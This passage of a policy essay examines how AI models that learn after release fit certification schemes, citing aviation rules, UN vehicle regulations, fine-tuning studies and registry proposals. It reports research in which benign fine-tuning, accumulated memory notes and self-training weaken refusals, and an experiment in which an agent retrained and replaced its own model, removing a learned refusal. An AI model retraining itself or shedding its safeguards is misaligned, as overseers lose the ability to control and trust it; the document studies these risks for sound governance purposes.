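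The FAA gives learning AI a low priority. In 2024 it expected methods for assuring such systems to remain at an early research stage for more than three years. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gives June 2026 as the target date for an industry standard on machine learning in aircraft, and the FAA's roadmap lists their standard as one for learned AI. AIA, the trade association for US aerospace companies, considers current certification largely suitable for learned AI but expects learning AI to need new regulatory approaches. Its members would benefit from looser rules, so its agreement with the FAA suggests that the technical obstacle is real.

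### Why regulators want the learning to stop

The FAA's main reason is that it is "not possible to qualify each version" of a model that changes in operation, so any assessment would have to cover the learning itself. A system might learn something false, or something true only of unusual conditions, and become less safe than the version the regulator approved. The FAA suggests that systems that keep learning may need new regulations, for example on active monitoring or repeated certification.

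Testing can't easily fill this gap, because aviation tolerates so few failures. The usual target is less than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers therefore rely heavily on evidence about the design, tracing each piece of software to a requirement and each requirement to something the aircraft has to do.

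Even when a neural network is frozen, nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government research report, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. But if a thousand aircraft carry the same frozen network, every hour that any of them flies is evidence about all of them. That hour would reveal much less about the others if each aircraft learned separately.

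Engineers could instead let part of the system keep learning and put fixed limits on its outputs. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks the outputs and hands control to a simpler backup if they exceed those limits. The FAA lists this as a research topic and asks why the manufacturer doesn't use the backup all the time if it can guarantee safety. A plausible answer is that the backup is less capable. Approval would then depend mainly on the monitor and the backup, and the monitor would have to hand over control early enough for the backup to recover the aircraft.

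### NASA's adaptive flight control

NASA flew a roughly similar system in the 2000s on a modified F-15 fighter. The system used a neural network whose weights changed in flight, and was meant to help a pilot keep control of a damaged aircraft.

A conventional flight controller uses a model of the undamaged aircraft to work out how to move the control surfaces. If part of the tail jams, the aircraft stops responding as the model predicts. NASA's network added a correction to the controller's commands, based on the difference between the desired and actual responses. Its update rule changed each weight in proportion to that difference, and a second term pulled the weights back towards zero so that they couldn't grow without limit.

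The learning was far narrower than the example model's, because only the correction adapted and the controller underneath it stayed fixed. The engineers simulated the failures in software, and the pilot could switch off the experiment and return to the aircraft's ordinary flight controls.

John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported mixed results in 2007. Pilots flew in formation with and without the adaptation while software held one stabilator, a movable horizontal tail surface, in a fixed position. The network generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch, but in roll it made the aircraft prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's movements and make them worse. NASA revised the design, and in later flights with failed control surfaces the new version did better than both the old one and the controller without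 adaptation. Around 2011 NASA tried much simpler designs on an F/A-18. The simplest had one changing number for pitch and one for roll.

The oscillation is a good reason for the regulators' caution. A pilot adjusts to the aircraft while the controller is also adjusting, so a network that behaves well in a simulation without a pilot may still behave badly when a pilot is flying. The oscillation can also appear within seconds, too soon for anyone to examine the new weights.

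A 2008 review by Stephen Jacklin, also of NASA, found that learning controllers had not entered commercial use because nobody had settled how to certify them. Engineers had no guide to the process, no tools for showing that a controller would stay stable and its learning would converge, and no agreed measures of how well it should perform in abnormal conditions. They can calculate how much extra delay or amplification a fixed controller can tolerate before the aircraft starts to oscillate, but an adaptive controller's tolerance depends on its current weights, and so on everything that has happened in the flight so far. In 2024, the FAA still described the assurance of learning systems as a research problem.

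### A software number for vehicles

Carmakers update software far more often than aircraft makers do, and regulators have had to decide when an update affects a vehicle's approval. UN Regulation 156, which took effect in January 2021, uses a software identification number for this purpose. The regulation covers updates made in a workshop as well as those sent over the air, according to the software company itemis.

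A vehicle type needs separate approvals for steering, braking and so on, each under its own UN regulation. For each approval, the manufacturer can assign an RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN), where X is the regulation's number. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) defines the RXSWIN as an identifier that represents information about the software relevant to that approval. The manufacturer must change the number if modifying this software leads to an extended or new approval. Otherwise the number can stay the same.

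Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, gives the example of steering, which falls under UN Regulation 79. When the steering software changes, the approval certificate is extended and the new software gets the number R79SWIN 0024. The manufacturer tells the authorities that it may install this software on cars already on the road. At a car's periodic inspection, officials can then check whether its software is authorised.

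Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether the approval documents need changing, whether the earlier test results still cover the vehicle, and whether any change in its functions affects the approval. Three hypothetical updates show what then happens to the number.

| Update | Does the software change? | Does the steering number change? |
|---|---|---|
| A fix to the music player | Yes | No |
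| Faster steering code, with the old test results still valid | Yes | No |
| Steering assistance at higher speeds, which needs an extended approval | Yes | Yes |

Two cars can therefore have the same steering number but different steering software. The regulation also requires the manufacturer to keep a register of the software versions behind each number, along with hashes or other data for checking their integrity. Inspectors can use the number to check whether the approval covers a car. After an accident, investigators can look in the register to find out what software the car was supposed to be running.

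The arrangement relies heavily on the manufacturer, which first judges whether an update matters. Authorities audit the manufacturer's procedures and certify them for up to three years at a time. Some systems may also have no number. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, an entry on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises an official note on the revised version. According to this summary, a manufacturer must assign a number for every approval it assesses during an update to registered vehicles, unless it plans no software updates for that system.

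This works for shared updates. A carmaker could retrain a lane-keeping network every month, check that the old test results still covered it, and send it to every car under the same number. It works badly for learning inside the car, because the regulation defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version. If a car changed its own weights, no package would arrive to prompt an assessment. The number would stay the same, but the car's weights would no longer match the hashes in the register.

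### The 2026 rules on automated driving

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of the two instruments, draft UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice (2026), it will count as adopted unless enough countries object within six months, which puts the deadline around the end of January 2027.

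The other instrument is a global technical regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists its main requirements. A manufacturer needs a safety management system and a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle can drive safely). It must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor it after release. The summary mentions neither a ban on learning in use nor a procedure for approving it. The drafters also had not settled how to handle ordinary updates. Their May 2026 work list, as described by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), left "system updates and thresholds" for later.

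A manufacturer might therefore argue in its safety case that a car can learn safely, but it would struggle to support this because its track and road tests would have covered only the weights the car had at the time. Monitoring after release also works best if the cars are alike. If one car brakes too late, the manufacturer can look for the same fault in the others and correct it everywhere. But if each car has learned separately, the fault may exist in only one of them.

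### What freezing gives up

Freezing the weights is most limiting in situations that nobody trained for. NASA's network was meant to handle damage that engineers couldn't predict in detail. If an aircraft's tail jams in flight, an update approved a month later is too late to help the pilot. Engineers can prepare some responses in advance, for instance by storing controller settings for different speeds and altitudes, but only for conditions they have thought of.

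A frozen model can also go out of date. EASA's concept paper warns of model drift, in which the conditions of use move away from the training data. A network that recognises runways might fail on new lighting or markings, and would keep failing until the manufacturer trained, assessed and installed a replacement. A model that learned on board might correct itself sooner, or might become less accurate after a few unusual landings. Waiting for the replacement seems better for a system that can cause a crash, particularly if the operator can restrict its use in the meantime.

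The argument for freezing the weights is weaker for the example model. Few of its requests put lives at risk, and users may benefit when it adapts to a long document. A provider that wanted a good frozen model might also have to train it differently, because the end-to-end design described earlier prepares the released weights for later updates.

### Would a reset count as freezing?

Under EASA's definition, updates that the system discards after each request probably count as online learning, because the parameters change during operation on data from that operation. The definition has no exception for a reset, although its other names for online learning, "continual or adaptive learning", might suggest that the changes have to last. A model with a reset can still meet the FAA's description of learned AI as fixed and deterministic if the regulator treats the released weights and the update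 rule as one program. That program always produces the same output when it gets the same complete input and its arithmetic rounds the same way each time.

As explained earlier, some layers that update their weights are equivalent to attention with fixed weights. It would be odd for a regulator to approve such a layer under one description and reject it under the other.

A reset also partly resolves the FAA's objection about versions. The manufacturer can test the whole program with its updates switched on, and what the model learns from one request can't affect the next. But the tests have to use complete sequences of inputs, because the final weights depend on the order of the inputs, as in the worked example. EASA defines a stable model as one whose output changes only slightly when its input changes slightly. For a model that learns and resets, "input" would have to mean everything the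 model has received since the last reset.

Resetting the weights gives less protection the longer the model runs between resets. The example model makes about ten updates per request. A flight controller that updated 50 times a second and reset only after landing would make 1.8 million on a ten-hour flight. Resetting NASA's network after each flight would not have prevented the oscillation, which happened in flight. A regulator could therefore reasonably accept resets for a model that handles short requests and that the manufacturer has tested with its updates running, but not for a controller that learns throughout a flight.

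A reset also removes evidence. If a car returned to its released weights after a crash, its software number and hashes would be correct, but the weights it was using when it crashed would be gone. EASA's concept paper already calls for AI systems to record data for accident investigators. For a model that resets, that data would have to include every input since the last reset before the crash.

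## What tests of the released version show about later versions

Aviation regulators freeze a model's weights so that its test results keep applying. When a model keeps learning, anyone who relies on its certificate has to assume that later versions would pass the same tests. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) says that "the evaluation has a half-life", because its results describe the model less accurately as it keeps learning.

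The assumption may still be reasonable, because many changes to the weights have no noticeable effect. Whether it is reasonable depends on how much behaviour varies from one set of weights to another, which researchers can measure.

### Testing one model or many

Suppose an evaluator sends a fixed model 3,000 harmful requests, chosen at random from those that users might send, and the model refuses them all. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3000. That chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.1%, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than that.

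Now suppose the model retains its updates, so each copy's weights depend on its user's history. The evaluator takes copies with 30 different histories, runs 100 tests on each, and again finds no failures. A copy is bad if it fails at least 3% of the time, and 100 tests have about a 95% chance of revealing such a copy. If a share q of all histories produces bad copies, the chance of seeing no failures is at most (1 − 0.95q)^30, which stays above 5% until q reaches about 10%. So after the same 3,000 tests, up to 10% of histories could still lead to a bad copy, which for the example model would be 50,000 of its 500,000 users.

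The second set of tests provides less information because tests of the same copy partly repeat one another. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per copy and ρ measures how much more alike two results are when they come from the same copy. If all copies behave identically, ρ is 0 and the 3,000 tests are equivalent to 3,000 independent tests. If ρ is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 275, and the limit on the average failure rate rises from 0.1% to roughly 1.1%. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to only 30.

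This problem is mostly avoided when updates are discarded after each request. Every request then starts from the released weights, so 3,000 tests with updates switched on cover 3,000 separate short histories, and the 0.1% limit still applies. But the test inputs must resemble what users send, including long documents, because a short prompt may end before the first update. When updates are shared, all users have the same weights on a given day. Tests support the 0.1% limit for that day's version, but the evaluator needs some other reason to apply it to the next day's.

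### Harmless training that weakens refusals

In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model, even on harmless data, could make it refuse fewer harmful requests. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, each with 8 to 32 billion weights. They made most versions by training an adapter for 200 steps on 1,600 examples from one of five ordinary datasets. They then gave each version 288 harmful requests and used another language model to judge whether it complied.

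Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. The original Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the requests. Compliance rose by at least 10 points in nine of its 15 versions with adapters, which complied with 34% to 59%. The original refused to explain how to rob a bank. It began to write a plan after training on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, but still refused after the same amount of training on mathematics problems.

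The table covers seven of the models, each of which Cao and colleagues trained three times on each dataset with different random seeds.

| Training data | Versions in which compliance rose by 10 points or more | Rise in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | Median 22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | Median 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 | Median 15 points |
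| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 3 of 21 | 23 to 35 points in one model, little change in the rest |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 | Little change |

The data that did the most damage was also the most like ordinary chatbot traffic, in which people ask for something and get a helpful answer. A small amount was enough. In a sample of the runs that ended with weaker refusals, compliance had typically risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after 25 steps, or 200 examples. At about 100 tokens per example, the full run of 1,600 examples used around 160,000 tokens, less than the example model learns from in a day with one user who sends 20 requests. This isn't a forecast, because the example model's update rule could be much gentler, but the amount of data it learns from isn't small enough to rule out similar damage.

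Compliance also varied by chance, with a median difference of 5 points and a maximum of 26 between versions that differed only in their random seed. Two users who taught their copies the same things could therefore end up with copies that behave differently, and ρ measures this variation.

The result for mathematics may not be reliable. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two models, including Llama-3.1-8B again, became substantially less safe after adapter training on the same mathematics problems. Different training settings may explain the conflicting results. If so, a provider that finds a dataset safe to train on with some settings can't conclude that it is safe with others.

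A model with shared updates goes through many rounds of training, each starting from the result of the last. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested this on a small scale with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They trained each model on programming, German-language summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders, and merged each adapter into the weights before starting the next task. Both models ended up complying with more harmful requests than before, and the size of the increase depended on the order, especially on which task came last. A provider that tested its model only once a month might get a good or bad result depending on what the model had learned most recently.

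### Effects on unrelated behaviour

Training a model on a narrow subject can change how it behaves elsewhere. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They chose insecure examples on purpose, so the result is only weak evidence about ordinary updates.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied models that generate their own training tasks. In one method, called Absolute-Zero, a model alternates between inventing programming problems and solving them. These models received no harmful data, but all of them did worse on safety tests after training. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually, so no single moment would have told a provider to test again. Several of the models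 were base models, which developers hadn't yet trained to act as assistants, so they are imperfect stand-ins for a released chatbot. But a similar change occurred in SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains on its own failures. After this training, it stopped refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing websites.

Models also forget things unrelated to safety. *Continual Learning in Transition* cites a study in which domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension declined over successive rounds of fine-tuning. Among models with 1 to 7 billion weights, the larger ones forgot more. According to another study it cites, some of this forgetting is "spurious", meaning the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task. Spurious forgetting can be reversed, and freezing the bottom layers during training largely prevents it.

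In tests by Cao and colleagues, fine-tuned models with weakened refusals still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but this had less influence on their answers. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to tell the two kinds of request apart in the original models, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe worked as well in all 138 versions as it had in the originals, even in one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer begins, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the rest.

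### Learning without changing weights

Test results can also go out of date when the weights stay fixed. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave agents a store of notes on harmless tasks they had completed. The system added the three most relevant notes to each new task. With the notes, all seven models carried out harmful instructions more often on all three benchmarks. On a web-browsing benchmark, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

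A longer prompt alone might have caused this, so in a second version of the experiment Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was 38% with the extra instructions and 51% with the notes. When they read individual failures, they found that most of the notes described how to get a task done, not when to refuse. The same explanation might apply to Alpaca, whose examples also mostly show a model doing what it was asked.

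Shao and colleagues measured a larger effect in a programming agent with 480 billion weights. After three rounds of summarising its own past work, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for risky code, down from 99.4%.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could revise their own instructions, memory or tools with otherwise identical agents that could not. The agents that changed usually completed more tasks, but they also caused safety failures that the fixed agents did not, such as passing on private information that had been appropriate in an earlier task. Das and colleagues searched for tasks that would produce such failures, so the failure rates don't indicate how common the problem is, but the comparison makes it likely that the changes caused the failures. A certificate that depended only on the weights staying fixed would therefore miss some of these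 risks.

### An agent that retrained its own model

In the cases so far, somebody had decided that the model or agent would learn. The AI security company Irregular found that learning doesn't always require such a decision. Its *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes experiments in which one instance of a downloadable model worked as a programming agent and another instance of the same model ran an application that the agent had to maintain. The application translated ordinary requests into commands in an invented query language called kelp, and at first it got none of the test queries right.

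Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it, without mentioning training, to make the system handle their queries correctly. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights and training software, and it could deploy a new model. It concluded that the model was causing the problem, fine-tuned it, and replaced the old version. The application and all later instances of the agent then ran on the new weights.

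Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning if they had training tools and access to the weights, and less likely if there was an obvious fix in the application's code. Capable models suggested it even when nothing in the task or the code hinted at it, though they completed the whole process less reliably.

In further experiments, Irregular showed that a model updated in this way could learn sensitive information and later repeat it without access to the source. An agent's update also removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected every service that used the shared model.

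Irregular designed a situation in which retraining made sense, because no model could already know an invented language. The experiments show that an agent can replace its own model during routine maintenance, but not how often this happens in real companies. A hospital that ran the example model in this way could ask an agent to fix a form and end up with new weights in every department. Unlike gradual learning, this kind of change is easy to detect if the model is supposed to stay fixed, because the file's digest would no longer match the registered one.

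### Updates that leave most behaviour intact

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that fine-tuning causes much less forgetting than most researchers think. Experimenters often choose the settings that score best on the new task, which can be needlessly aggressive. When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task than more aggressive settings, but preserved 9.27 points more of the model's performance on earlier tasks. In another comparison, Llama-3.1-8B improved on a test of general knowledge with essentially no loss elsewhere.

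This is good evidence that severe forgetting is often avoidable, but weaker evidence that refusals survive. In their main experiments, Joshi and colleagues average scores for nine abilities, including refusing harmful prompts and resisting jailbreaks. If refusals fell by 18 points and the other eight scores stayed the same, the average would fall by only 2 points. A small drop in the average can therefore include a large drop in refusals, the ability that a safety certificate covers.

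Cao and colleagues trained 42 adapter versions of the seven models on mathematics or medical questions, and refusals barely changed in 39 of them. Refusals changed a lot in the other three, which were all versions of the same model. A tool that learns from one kind of specialised data, like the hiring tool above, may therefore keep its tested behaviour better than a general chatbot would, but its provider would still have to check.

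### Which variants the evidence covers

The evidence is strongest for shared updates. Shao and colleagues followed models through hundreds of steps of training on their own output. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado merged updates one after another, but for only three rounds, while a provider that merged daily would go through 365 a year. Cursor's Composer went through many rounds in a real product and developed some unwanted behaviors, but the company was looking at how well it programmed, not whether it refused harmful requests.

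The closest evidence on retained updates is the variation among the versions that Cao and colleagues trained, which stand in for copies that different users have each taught something different. None of these studies follows the copies of many real users for months, so nobody has a good estimate of ρ for a real service.

Evidence is thinnest for discarded updates. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) concludes that test-time training can weaken a model's protections. If this training works by specialising the model in one input, as Hübotter and colleagues suggest, it could in theory make the model less likely to refuse a harmful request, for example one at the end of a long, innocent document. Any such effect would disappear when the weights are reset, and tests on long inputs could detect it before release.

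### Limiting the size of an update

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests "drift bounds", which would require a model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. It is difficult to choose what to measure, because changing very few weights can change behaviour a great deal, as GPT-6 Astra's repair of a small model showed.

A limit on how far a model's internal numbers may move could also reject the version that refuses harmful requests more reliably. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how far training had turned the "refusal direction", a pattern in those numbers that researchers associate with refusing. They compared two ways of protecting refusals, both of which mixed 500 stored safety examples into the 5,000 training examples for each task. One method trained the model on written refusals and helpful answers. The other, called distillation,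 penalised the model whenever its predictions on the safety examples moved away from the original model's. Training on written answers turned the refusal direction further than distillation did, but the resulting model complied with fewer harmful requests.

A limit on behaviour is more useful. On Mistral, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado got the following average changes from the original model.

| Method | Compliance with harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests that look suspicious |
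|---|---|---|
| Training on written answers | Down 51.1 points | Up 53.4 points |
| Distillation | Down 5.4 points | Up 5.1 points |

The first method makes the model refuse so many more harmless requests that it is no longer the one the evaluators tested, though the method might seem safer. Distillation preserves test results better because it keeps both rates close to their original values, but it would also preserve the original model's faults.

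Other methods restrict the updates themselves. *RefusalGuard* restricts them to protect the model's refusals. After mathematics training, it preserved safety much better than ordinary adapters while keeping competitive mathematics scores. Joshi and colleagues lowered the learning rate. None of these methods guarantees how the model will behave on untested requests.

### Testing before keeping an update

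A provider can also let the model learn freely and keep an update only if it passes a test. Joshi and colleagues describe such a rule with a "forgetting budget". The provider chooses the version that gains most on the new task among those whose average loss on earlier abilities is at most a fixed amount, ε. For a safety certificate, the provider would need a separate limit on the drop in refusals, because the average loss can stay within ε even when one ability drops sharply.

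Even a good test, used every day, will eventually let a bad merge through. Suppose that one in 20 of the example model's daily merges is bad and that the test catches 95% of bad merges. There would be about 18 bad merges in a year, and about a 60% chance that at least one got through. The provider therefore also has to monitor the versions it has accepted.

Checking the model's internal numbers could be quicker than full testing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes such checks could eventually run on every batch of updates and detect damage before it affects behaviour. The probe used by Cao and colleagues comes close to this. Across their 138 versions, the gap it measured just before the answer tended to be smaller when compliance with harmful requests had risen more (rank correlation −0.87). But the probe would have passed every version if they had applied it only at the end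 of the user's request. A regulator that relied on a probe would have to know where in the model to look, and the right place might change as the model learned.

### Sampling the running copies

When copies retain their updates, a provider can test a random sample of them, since it can't test every copy every day. The table uses the same definition of a bad copy as before and assumes 100 tests per copy with no failures.

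| Copies in the sample | Total tests | Share of copies that could still be bad | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3,000 | 10% | 50,000 |
| 315 | 31,500 | 1% | 5,000 |
| 3,150 | 315,000 | 0.1% | 500 |

The largest sample would need about 3% as many prompts as the example model answers in a day, so a provider could repeat the test regularly. It would have to, because the copies keep learning after the test. A simple random sample is inefficient if damage builds up gradually, as it did in the experiments by Shao and colleagues. The provider should test more of the copies that are used most heavily, because their weights have probably changed the most.

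The provider should run the tests on a duplicate of the model and then delete the duplicate. Otherwise the model could learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer. Each duplicate would contain whatever the user had taught their copy, so an outside evaluator would need permission to handle private information.

### Undoing an update

A model that has become less safe is unlikely to recover on its own, so the provider has to restore an earlier version. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, agents became less safe early on and never returned to their original level of safety, and in runs of more than 800 steps they kept getting worse.

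With discarded updates, the model returns to the released checkpoint automatically after each request. With retained updates, going back to that checkpoint also erases everything useful that a user has taught the copy, so the provider would need to save intermediate versions. With shared updates, a provider that keeps daily checkpoints can go back to the last good one, if it can identify it. This is hard if the decline is gradual, and if the provider took 30 days to notice a fault, the example model would already have answered 300 million requests.

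Removing one bad update and keeping the later ones is harder still. In the experiment by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, each adapter started from weights that contained the previous ones. Subtracting the second adapter would leave the third attached to a model it wasn't trained on, and nobody would have tested that combination either. The provider would have to go back to the version before the bad update and repeat all the later training.

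## What a rule could name instead of a checkpoint

In December 2025 Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued that learning after release could disrupt AI regulation. If using a model changes it, there could be at least as many models as users. Audits before release would become much less useful. Control over a model's safety would also shift from developers, who understand it, to users, who mostly don't. Wilf-Townsend calls these predictions speculative and says such learning might turn out to be little more than better memory.

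### Where the argument holds

The number of models depends on what happens to the updates. Wilf-Townsend's count fits when each user's updates are kept, because every user then has a separate version. If updates are shared, all users have the same version. If they are discarded, a rule can treat the released checkpoint and its update method as one model.

To show how audits lose value, Wilf-Townsend imagines a drug company or university laboratory whose work gradually makes a model better at dangerous biology. If the model discards its updates after each request, the audit stays valid because no changes accumulate. If each user's copy keeps its own updates, the laboratory's copy could become dangerous while the others stay the same, and an auditor would have to find it among 500,000 copies. If updates are shared, the new ability could spread to everyone, but the auditor would have only one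 new version a day to test. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that safety measures now have a "last-mover advantage", which they lose if users' text keeps changing the model afterwards.

When the provider runs the model, control shifts less than the argument implies. With shared updates, someone who sends 20 requests a day supplies one part in 500,000 of that day's training text, though a group of attackers could supply much more. With retained updates, users decide what their copies learn, but the provider decides how they learn and can switch the learning off. The developer loses control only when somebody downloads a copy. This matters because rules based on large training runs could focus on a few big companies and spare users the burden, as Caputo (2025) explains.

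The argument is therefore strongest for retained updates on users' own computers, and it hardly applies to discarded updates.

### Certifying the update rule and its limits

Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators could control how developers allow their models to change. A certificate would cover the starting weights, the update rule and limits on the result, much like the AI Act's exception for planned changes. But the result also depends on what users send, so the certificate's usefulness depends on how well those limits are chosen.

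*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) describes a way to check one kind of limit. Before training, the developer declares which questions the update should affect and publishes a hash of the declaration so nobody can rewrite it later. After training, the developer sends users' questions from outside that area to both the old and new versions and counts how often the answers differ, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. If none of the first 172 answers differs, the developer can be 95% confident that the update changes less than 2% of answers outside the declared area.

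Ordinary updates do badly on this test. When Usama and Qadir trained adapters for narrow tasks, only about 7–36% of the answers that changed were inside the declared area. Training one model on medical exam questions changed 9.9% of its answers on other subjects. Its accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points, so a standard accuracy test would have shown nothing wrong. When the training also penalised the model for departing from its old answers on a sample of questions, several kinds of update could meet a 5% limit. Confirming this took between a few hundred and a few thousand questions.

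Most of those questions were multiple choice, and the method fails for open-ended chat. Processing the requests in different batches changed the substance of 11–21% of answers even when the model was unchanged, and no update received a certificate. The provider of the example model would also struggle to declare an area in advance, as it would with an FDA change plan.

The limits also add up, so after 20 daily merges with a 5% limit each, the combined guarantee would allow every answer to have changed. The provider could instead compare each day's version with the January release, but a year of useful learning would probably change far more than 5% of answers. The method counts improvements outside the declared area as violations because it measures where an update acts, not whether it helps.

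This kind of certificate therefore suits a tool with a narrow purpose, such as the hiring tool described earlier. For a general chatbot, a regulator could certify the procedure for updating it. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) proposes that every update leave evidence for reviewers, pass set tests and be reversible. A provider could meet these requirements for one shared update a day, but not for updates made in the middle of an answer.

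### Registering running copies

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving an ID to each running "instance" of an AI system. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance and accident history. An AI system's ID could link to its test results, earlier incidents and the company running it. After an accident, an investigator would know whom to contact and whether the same instance had caused trouble before.

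For most purposes, Chan and colleagues treat an instance as one user's chat session. That works if each session's updates are discarded. A copy that retains its updates carries what it learned in one session into the next, so the registry would need an entry for each copy as a whole, which comes to 500,000 entries for the example model.

A permanent ID doesn't show what a copy has learned since it was registered. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) would link each AI agent's identifier to its model version, but a copy of the example model becomes a new version about ten times per request. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by leaving the weights out of the identity. It proposes that a robot's operator sign a document stating the robot's purpose, what it must not do, which abilities it may use and who may update it. A hash of this document serves as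 the robot's identity. The robot can learn freely within these limits, but extending them requires the operator's signature and produces a new hash. For example, the robot may learn to grip a flexible glass shelf lower down, but it can't give itself permission to override its grip limits when it is uncertain.

Software outside the model enforces the limits by checking each action before it happens. Qin and colleagues tested such checks against 32 attempts to get round them. A check on the names of actions let 75% of the attempts through, while one that traced what each action did let none. They were testing their own design, and they acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if the software recognises every effect of an action, which is impossible in general for unrestricted actions. The check would also do little for a chatbot, because sending a recipe and sending instructions for a weapon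 are the same action: sending text. Making the operator sign constantly would not help much either, since people who have to approve too many requests stop reading them.

Registration also creates risks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that people could steal IDs and that an ID linked to a user could reveal private information. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, mainly with systems that make payments or contact people, and would still let systems without an ID use online services.

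### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules for the most advanced AI should apply mainly to companies rather than to particular models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general AI research and development. They think AI is more like banking than like drugs, because the safety of a widely used model depends on the developer's continuing work on it. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does after shipping it, but they supervise whole banks because a bank's mistakes can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

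Under such a law, nobody would have to decide when a learning model becomes a new one or which updates count as training compute. The company would report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models. Between reports, it would also disclose major decisions, whether it called the result a new model or an update. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a threshold counting all the compute used to run a learning model would cover too many models to identify the most capable.

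A company might try to stay below the limit by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few leading developers. They have a weaker reply to the objection that small companies could also build dangerous models. The example model's original training would have cost about $7 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, so its provider could be far below the limit. If dangerous abilities spread widely, Ball and Ramakrishnan still see a need for special rules for the leading companies, but they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

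Wilf-Townsend notes that learning after release weakens this approach too, because rules about how a company develops its models matter less if important changes happen later. The problem is smaller when a provider hosts the copies, because a regulator can hold it responsible for what they learn. This is much harder with downloaded copies. Goemans and colleagues likewise think regulating companies is poorly suited to models that anyone can download. They add that licences could favour established companies and that compliance could become a formality.

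According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years. This poor record of self-regulation is a good reason not to let companies write all their own rules, but it isn't an argument against supervising companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach allows anything from public reports to inspections as strict as those at nuclear power plants.

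### Who is liable for what a user teaches a model?

Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and the model then gradually learns to discriminate against clients through an insurance agent's ordinary use. The agent caused the change but didn't intend it and had no good way to detect it. The developer knew how to test for discrimination but no longer controlled the model, and the software company had chosen to sell it for a use with particular legal risks. Wilf-Townsend leaves open which of them should pay.

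A reasonable starting point is to hold liable whoever could most easily have prevented the harm. If the copy runs on a company's servers, that is usually the company operating the update rule, since it can test copies, restrict what they learn or reset them, whereas the insurance agent can do none of this. A user who deliberately trains a model to break the law would be liable instead, though such users may be hard to find or unable to pay. When updates are shared, one user's text could help cause harm to another, but usually no single user contributes enough to blame, so liability would again fall on the company.

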